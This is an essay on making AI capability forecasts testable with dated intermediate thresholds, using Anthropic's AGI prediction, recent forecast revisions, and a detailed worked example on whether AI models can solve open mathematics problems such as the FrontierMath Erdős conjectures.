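A forecaster who decides what a result means only after seeing it can explain away almost anything. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* shows how to make a prediction testable earlier. Anthropic had said it expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. The post's author gave this about a 6% chance, but didn't expect it to be clearly false until July 2027. He therefore worked backwards from the prediction to what AI systems should be able to do inside an AI company at earlier dates.

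By March 2026, AI systems should succeed more than half the time at engineering tasks that take a person a day, by June at two-week tasks, and by September at tasks of many months. The series also sets a stricter standard for shorter tasks, requiring 90% success by September on those that take a few weeks. OpenAI's October estimate of 46% on two-to-four-hour research tasks falls short even of the March level. The comparison is imperfect because the series concerned engineering, but it counts against the prediction well before July 2027.

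The post also explains why the share of code that AI writes is a poor threshold. AI wrote much of Anthropic's code in 2025, yet employees reported that it sped them up by only 20% to 40%.

The Redwood series has dates but no probability for each step and no stated update. The party-planning company could include all three:

| Deadline | Threshold | Chance of meeting it | Forecast if met | Forecast if missed |
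|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | 25 of 50 whole parties | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| December 2027, if June was met | 45 of 50 parties, food and cake only | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| December 2027, if June was missed | 45 of 50 parties, food and cake only | 20% | 30% | 5% |

Each row averages to the forecast it starts from. The company may depart from the table if something unforeseen happens, but it should write down why. It also has to arrange the trials, because without them nobody will know whether a threshold has been met. The forecast should start changing before the deadline. If no product is close by May, it should already have fallen most of the way to 10%.

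### Measuring very low success rates

Early thresholds can be set at success rates so low that ordinary tests usually produce no successes. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a tester who tries a task ten times will see no successes about 99% of the time. If the rate rises to 1 in 100, she will still see none about 90% of the time, so she could easily miss a tenfold improvement.

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) estimates success rates with a method called PassUntil. It keeps generating answers to a problem until *r* of them are correct, then divides *r* by the number of attempts, which could reach 100,000. It is better to wait for at least two successes, because stopping at the first makes the estimate too high on average, about 4.7% when the true rate is 1%. Using (*r* − 1) / (attempts − 1) removes that bias.

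Hu and colleagues trained small models of increasing size and fitted the curve

success rate = exp(−c × N^(−α))

where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model, and *c* and *α* come from the data. Using models of up to 1.5 billion values, they predicted that one with 2.4 billion would succeed in 5.987% of attempts at a set of programming problems. The actual figure was 5.990%. Other predictions were less exact. On a film-guessing task, the same approach predicted 0.31% and the model managed 0.26%. The larger model was only 1.6 times the size of the largest one they had used, so the experiment supports projecting one step ahead, not all the way from 1% to 95%.

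Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how risk grows with usage instead of model size. They estimated how likely each of a few hundred prompts was to produce a harmful answer, then used the ten most likely to do so to predict the worst case among many more prompts. When they projected from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten. That is accurate enough to warn a company that somebody will probably get a dangerous answer. But these forecasts cover more use of the same model, and don't directly predict how the next model will behave.

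A model that fails a problem 16 times might be unable to solve it, or might have a 1% success rate, in which case it would almost certainly solve the problem at least once in 1,000 attempts. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that testing more problems 16 times each generally can't remove this ambiguity. In four sets of public results, 16 attempts per problem left the failure rate after 1,000 attempts uncertain by a factor that ranged from 1.5 to more than 2,600. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a way to forecast from small samples, but such forecasts depend on assumptions about how difficulty varies between problems.

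When whole attempts are too expensive to repeat thousands of times, testers can start the system at each stage of the task and combine the results. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a case in which two models failed all ten runs at each of four stages. The researchers assumed the stages were independent and put the chance of completing the whole task below 1 in 2,700. Besides relying on that assumption, this method starts the system from states that may differ from those it would reach by itself. Other researchers have found that such estimates can be too low.

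### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Low success rates can help forecast high ones only if models succeed occasionally before they succeed reliably. Researchers disagree about how often that happens. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" in 2022, where small models do no better than chance on a task but performance rises sharply beyond some model size. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps may come from the choice of measure, because the probability a model gives to the right words rises smoothly.

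Wang and colleagues showed with arithmetic how a task with several steps can create such a jump. A pass mark can do the same, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. Suppose a model's essays average 40 points, with a standard deviation of 10, and the pass mark is 70. About 0.1% pass. If the average rises by 20 points to 60, 16% pass, and if it rises by another 20 points to 80, 84% pass.

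Hu and colleagues object that a smooth underlying measure doesn't explain away the leap in correct answers, which are what users care about. They also found smooth but accelerating improvement. On five of eight tasks with deliberately odd rules, success rose faster than their curve allowed. On the other three, some small models never succeeded in 100,000 tries, so they couldn't tell whether the same was true. They suggest that a better internal method takes over as models grow, but call their own test of this superficial. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) goes further and reports real discontinuities in miniature models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites work that found emergent abilities harder to predict than others but not wholly unpredictable.

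The forecaster can allow for this without settling the dispute. By the company's numbers, if products are going to organise 45 of 50 parties by the end of 2028, there is an 83% chance that one will organise 25 of 50 by June 2027. If she thinks the ability could arrive suddenly, she might lower that chance to 60%. With everything else unchanged, meeting the threshold would then raise her forecast to only 42%, and missing it would lower her forecast to 21% rather than 10%. This halves the average change in her forecast, to about 10 percentage points.

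### Two forecasts that changed in early 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours. On 5 March, having since joined METR, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

Her main reason was Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR had measured at about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. Of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, it had solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. On Planned Obsolescence, she also cites demonstrations in which agents wrote a browser and a C compiler. She argues that very long projects are often collections of shorter ones, so an agent that can do 80-hour tasks might manage much larger projects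 by dividing them up.

It was reasonable for Cotra to raise her forecast, but the measurement alone doesn't yield 100 hours. Starting from 12 hours, doubling every four months gives about 68 hours after ten months. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which becomes about 30 to 370 hours at the same growth rate. The bottom of that range lies within Cotra's January forecast. Her new figure therefore relied on faster doubling, the demonstrations or the argument about dividing up projects. The tasks in the demonstrations were specified much more precisely than METR's.

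A large revision doesn't prove that the first forecast was careless. In January she put the chance of a horizon above 40 hours at about 20%, and by March she thought it more likely than not. If her forecasts were well calibrated, a 20% probability could still rise to 50% or more up to 40% of the time. The new forecast is hard to score because 40 hours is far above 16 hours, the limit of METR's reliable measurements. An early threshold should be well within the range that its test can measure.

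Redwood Research's post on large programming jobs reports a similar change of mind. Its author raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%. Several new models had beaten his expectations, he expected a big increase in training, and he had seen agents do software jobs that would take people months or years.

The demonstrations deserve more weight than a vendor's video because he ran some of them himself and saw the failures. But those jobs, which are easy to check and need few new ideas, are an easier version of the target, and he thinks little current AI research resembles them. On a harder research task, his system made between a few days' and just over a week's worth of progress, and AI systems' judgement seemed to be improving more slowly than their other skills.

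He also made separate forecasts for different success rates. He expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at such software jobs even when they would take a person years, but that the jobs it completed 90% of the time would be ones that take a person hours or days. Raising the probability of automation by 2028 from 15% to 30% requires evidence only about 2.4 times as likely if automation is coming by then as if it isn't. AI completing software work that would take a person months is plausibly evidence of that strength. Raising the probability to 80% would be harder to justify. He says his numbers are unstable and that he had moved towards later dates in the week before he posted them.

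### Tasks that AI cannot do at all

A forecaster who watches only low success rates may greatly underestimate the probability of abilities that AI doesn't have yet. In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Epoch AI, 2025), Erdil argues that extrapolation works well for tasks AI can already do a little, and badly for the rest. He points to a 2016 list of what AI could and couldn't do, which left out programming, mathematics and answering questions. For tasks AI can't yet do, he would start from the amount of computation and experience the human brain uses, since that amount is enough to do them.

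Researchers still have to find a learning method as good as the brain's. Erdil assumes the search could take between roughly the amount of computing they have already used and 10^45 operations, an upper limit based on evolution. He treats each tenfold increase within that range as equally likely to be the one that succeeds. If researchers have used about 10^30 operations so far and that total grows a thousandfold by 2030, they will have covered three of the 15 tenfold steps, which gives a 20% chance of success by then. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then says the true figure should be well above 10% because developers can make up for a worse method with more computing.

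His historical point is strong, and it means a score of zero on a new test is weak evidence of a long wait. The estimate is much weaker, because it depends heavily on the assumed upper limit. With a limit of 10^60, the 20% would become 10%, and with 10^36 it would become 50%. Some abilities also failed to arrive when expected, such as the driverless cars that researchers predicted in 1995. The estimate also provides no prediction of what should happen by next June, so it can't replace dated thresholds. It can help set the starting forecast, and it is a reason not to let a few missed thresholds push that forecast close to zero.

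### The cost of a false alarm

Suppose retraining would cost the party-planning company $40,000, and being caught unprepared would cost $100,000. Retraining is worthwhile once the forecast exceeds 40%. At 30%, the company does nothing and has an expected loss of $30,000.

If the company waits to see whether a product organises 25 of 50 parties, there is a 50% chance that it will spend $40,000 on retraining and a 50% chance that the forecast will be 10% and it will do nothing. Its expected cost is $25,000, so the threshold is worth $5,000 to the company. The threshold of 43 parties is worth $2,750. A threshold of one published success is worth nothing, because neither a forecast of 31% nor one of 11% would change what the company does.

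Even the best of these thresholds produces many false alarms. There is a 25% chance that a product organises 25 parties, the company retrains everyone, and the full ability still doesn't arrive by the end of 2028. That risk is acceptable at these prices, but if retraining cost $60,000, the company would act only if the chance of the full ability arriving by then were above 60%. The threshold of 25 parties would then be worthless, while the stricter one would still save $1,750. Early thresholds therefore suit cheap steps that the company can reverse, such as pausing recruitment. The company may have to wait for stronger evidence before taking expensive steps.

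False alarms can also make people stop listening to forecasters. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his early dates, a "doomsayer" when he reconsidered his timeline in January. Forecasters should revise their dates when the evidence changes, but readers who remember only the earliest date may take the revision as proof that the warning was foolish. If the company tells its staff beforehand that a 50% forecast will trigger retraining, the staff will at least know that the company expects to be wrong about half the time.

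## A worked example: can AI solve open problems in mathematics?

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced new results from a model it had not released, in a post titled *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It published 722 manuscripts that it said solved, or made significant progress on, hundreds of open problems, questions that nobody had answered as far as mathematicians knew.

The claim "AI can solve open problems" omits most of the information needed to judge it. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Tao (2026) writes such claims as a template with eight blanks: at some point, some AI tools will accomplish some research tasks in some fields, at some expense, with some human supervision, some success rate and some level of quality. Before filling in the blanks, it helps to check what information the announcements include.

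### Reading the announcements

Tao complains that "successes are announced and failures are not", and that companies often don't disclose the number of attempts, the amount of human help and computing used, or how much of a solution was already in the literature. He described AI's record as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026).

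In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found solutions in existing papers that Bloom had missed.

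In August 2026 OpenAI published real proofs in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which describes them as "a selection of ten results". Willison (2026) noted that each had reportedly cost less than $2,000, but that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The proofs could still be correct, but the model had to come up with less on its own than the announcement suggested.

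OpenAI disclosed much more with the October release. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting manuscripts into 372 families of related results. Most of the manuscripts came from one fixed procedure and took, on average, as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, adds that for most results OpenAI gave a single prompt to a single agent. The exceptions include two of the most famous results, and people edited the write-up of one of these to make it easier to read.

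Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a success rate of 9%, but the true rate could be higher or lower. OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the model may have solved more. Some of the published proofs may also be wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that only 127 of the 372 came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Counting only those gives about 3%. By late October OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts, all without Lean proofs, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

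Even if the 9% figure had been perfectly checked, it would be hard to interpret, because OpenAI hasn't published the problems the model failed to solve. It would be a poor result if most of the 4,000 problems were obscure questions that a specialist could settle in a week, but an astonishing one if they were the 4,000 most studied problems in mathematics.

### Filling in the blanks

Two judges could score this version of the claim the same way: by the end of 2028, a commercially available AI model will solve at least half of a new list of significant open problems. The model gets one attempt at each problem, with at most $300 of computing and no human help, and must produce a proof or disproof that Lean accepts.

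A 50% success rate is enough to count as routine here because Lean catches wrong proofs and a failed attempt costs at most $300. Below 50%, a mathematician who brings one particular problem should expect not to get an answer, and it would be odd to call that routine.

Requiring a Lean proof leaves out understanding, which mathematicians also care about. In September OpenAI announced that its model had settled the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the 166-page proof is correct but have learned very little from it. Tao argues that the real goal includes clear explanation and acceptance by other mathematicians, which takes years. A forecaster who cares about understanding should ask about it separately.

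The ban on human help also excludes some successes. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) notes that mathematicians had just solved five open problems using the ordinary chat window of Meta's Muse Spark. This is good evidence that a public product can help mathematicians solve such problems, but not that it can solve them alone.

### Choosing the problems

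Competition results are a poor guide to whether AI can solve open problems. In 2025 an unreleased OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, in a test the company ran itself. Three former Olympiad winners graded the proofs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. By the 2026 Olympiad, several systems had full marks, as Ajeya Cotra noted when she scored her predictions. But the organisers choose problems they know strong teenagers can solve in a few hours, whereas nobody knows in advance how hard an open problem is, or even whether its statement is true.

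The First Proof project uses an intermediate kind of problem: questions that mathematicians have solved in their own research but never posted online. In the second round, expert referees who didn't know who or what had written the solutions passed at least one AI solution to seven of the ten problems. Tao puts the computing cost at tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. A problem counted as a success if any of four systems solved it, so someone using only one system should expect fewer than seven. With only ten problems, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is also wide, from about 35% to 93%.

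The best evidence on problems that are still open comes from a list that Bloom chose. He picked 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems on his site that were unsolved in August 2026 (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). He looked for problems whose solution would earn a person a paper in a high-level journal. He had previously criticised people for using his whole catalogue to measure AI, because many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known methods.

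A list of open problems also gets harder as AI solves the easier ones, because solved problems leave the list. Suppose a list has 20 problems that a model solves 80% of the time and 80 that it solves 1% of the time. The model will solve about 17 of the 100. If someone removes those and runs the same model on the other 83, it will solve only about four, so its success rate will fall from 17% to 5%.

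A fixed list avoids this until solutions start appearing in training data. Epoch AI, which runs the test, can then drop the problems solved before a model's training ended and compare all models on the rest. But scores on the shorter list aren't comparable with old scores on all 68 problems.

### Two solutions or five

Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. All the models used the same general-purpose scaffold and had a library of 476,000 mathematics papers but no internet connection. A separate program checked that each submission proved or disproved exactly the right statement. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

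Astra's success rate was therefore 2.9%, with a 95% interval of about 0.4% to 10%. At that rate a solution costs about $10,000 on average, but across the interval the average ranges from $3,000 to more than $80,000. The conjectures also aren't fully independent. Seven concern the same type of number set, so one new idea might settle several of them.

The budget rule affected Astra's score. Astra's prices weren't public yet, so the harness used Sol's, which were about half as high, and attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to about $550. In one of them, Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture on a 1931 problem, the first in Bloom's catalogue. The problem is to find how large the biggest of *n* whole numbers must be if every subset has a different total. Erdős conjectured that this number could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2^n, and Astra showed how to make it fall below any such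 fraction. The disproof cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score.

They also ran further attempts with bigger budgets and different settings, and across all attempts Astra solved five of the 68.

| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
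| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 attempts | |

A mathematician can use the result of two out of 68 to estimate how likely Astra is to solve one such problem if she gives it $300. The result of five out of 68 is more useful for estimating how many of the problems Astra can solve if people keep trying. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solution. The other models didn't get the same extra attempts, so it would be unfair to compare their zeros with Astra's five.

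The repeated attempts also help to compare Astra with Sol. If the two were equally good, Astra would get both successes by chance about a quarter of the time, so the scores alone are only weak evidence that Astra is better. But Astra solved problems 74 and 126 again in all eight further attempts, always for less than $300, and Sol had failed at both. Astra therefore seems better at these two problems. It also seems fairly consistent in which problems it can and can't solve, so running it again on a problem it has failed may be poor value.

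The test probably underestimates Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and then run out of money while writing it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme case, an 18-page AI proof that took 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalise. Even so, Astra did far better on problems with known answers, scoring 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4.

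### What has happened since October

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to the running count in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came together in OpenAI's October release. In one respect this is better evidence than the 372 families, because Bloom fixed his list in August, so OpenAI couldn't choose the problems after seeing which ones its model had solved.

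Seventeen out of 68 is still not a success rate, because it counts solutions from anyone, with any budget and any number of attempts. OpenAI also hasn't said how many of the 68 problems its model attempted. Even if that model solved all 17, its published solutions would cover only a quarter of the list.

### The verdicts

| Version of the claim | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI has solved open problems that mathematicians care about | True | Lean accepted solutions to problems that Bloom had picked beforehand |
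| A company can get hundreds of solutions by trying thousands of problems | Probably true | OpenAI has published them, but most lacked Lean proofs at release |
| AI can solve the problems that come up in a mathematician's own research | Often, with the best of several systems | Seven of ten in First Proof, a small sample |
| AI routinely solves significant open problems that someone else names | False for the models tested | Even the top of Astra's interval is 10%, far below half |
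| Mathematicians can leave open problems to AI | False | People still have to choose the questions and make sense of the proofs |

The conclusion that AI systems do not routinely solve open problems in mathematics applies to models that outsiders have tested. OpenAI's unreleased model is probably stronger than Astra, but nobody outside the company can yet measure by how much.

### The next threshold

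A useful early sign would be a model on public sale solving, by June 2027, at least five of the 51 problems still unsolved on 29 October, under the same $300 rule. Astra has solved none of them. A model with Astra's original 3% success rate would have less than a 2% chance of solving five or more, so luck is an unlikely explanation for any one model's success, but it becomes more likely if many models take the test. If solutions to some of the 51 are published before a model's training ends, the judge should drop those problems and require a tenth of the rest. Epoch AI already plans to test new models as they come out, so nobody has to organise a special trial.

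Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance to the full claim, that a model will solve half of a new list by the end of 2028. She thinks the early threshold has an 80% chance of being met if the full claim turns out to be true, and a 40% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of meeting the threshold is therefore 50%. She should raise her forecast for the full claim to 40% if the threshold is met and lower it to 10% if it isn't.

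Another release of several hundred solutions, with no list of the failures, should change her forecast much less. If she already thinks such a release is 95% likely by June, seeing it can't justify a forecast above about 26%.
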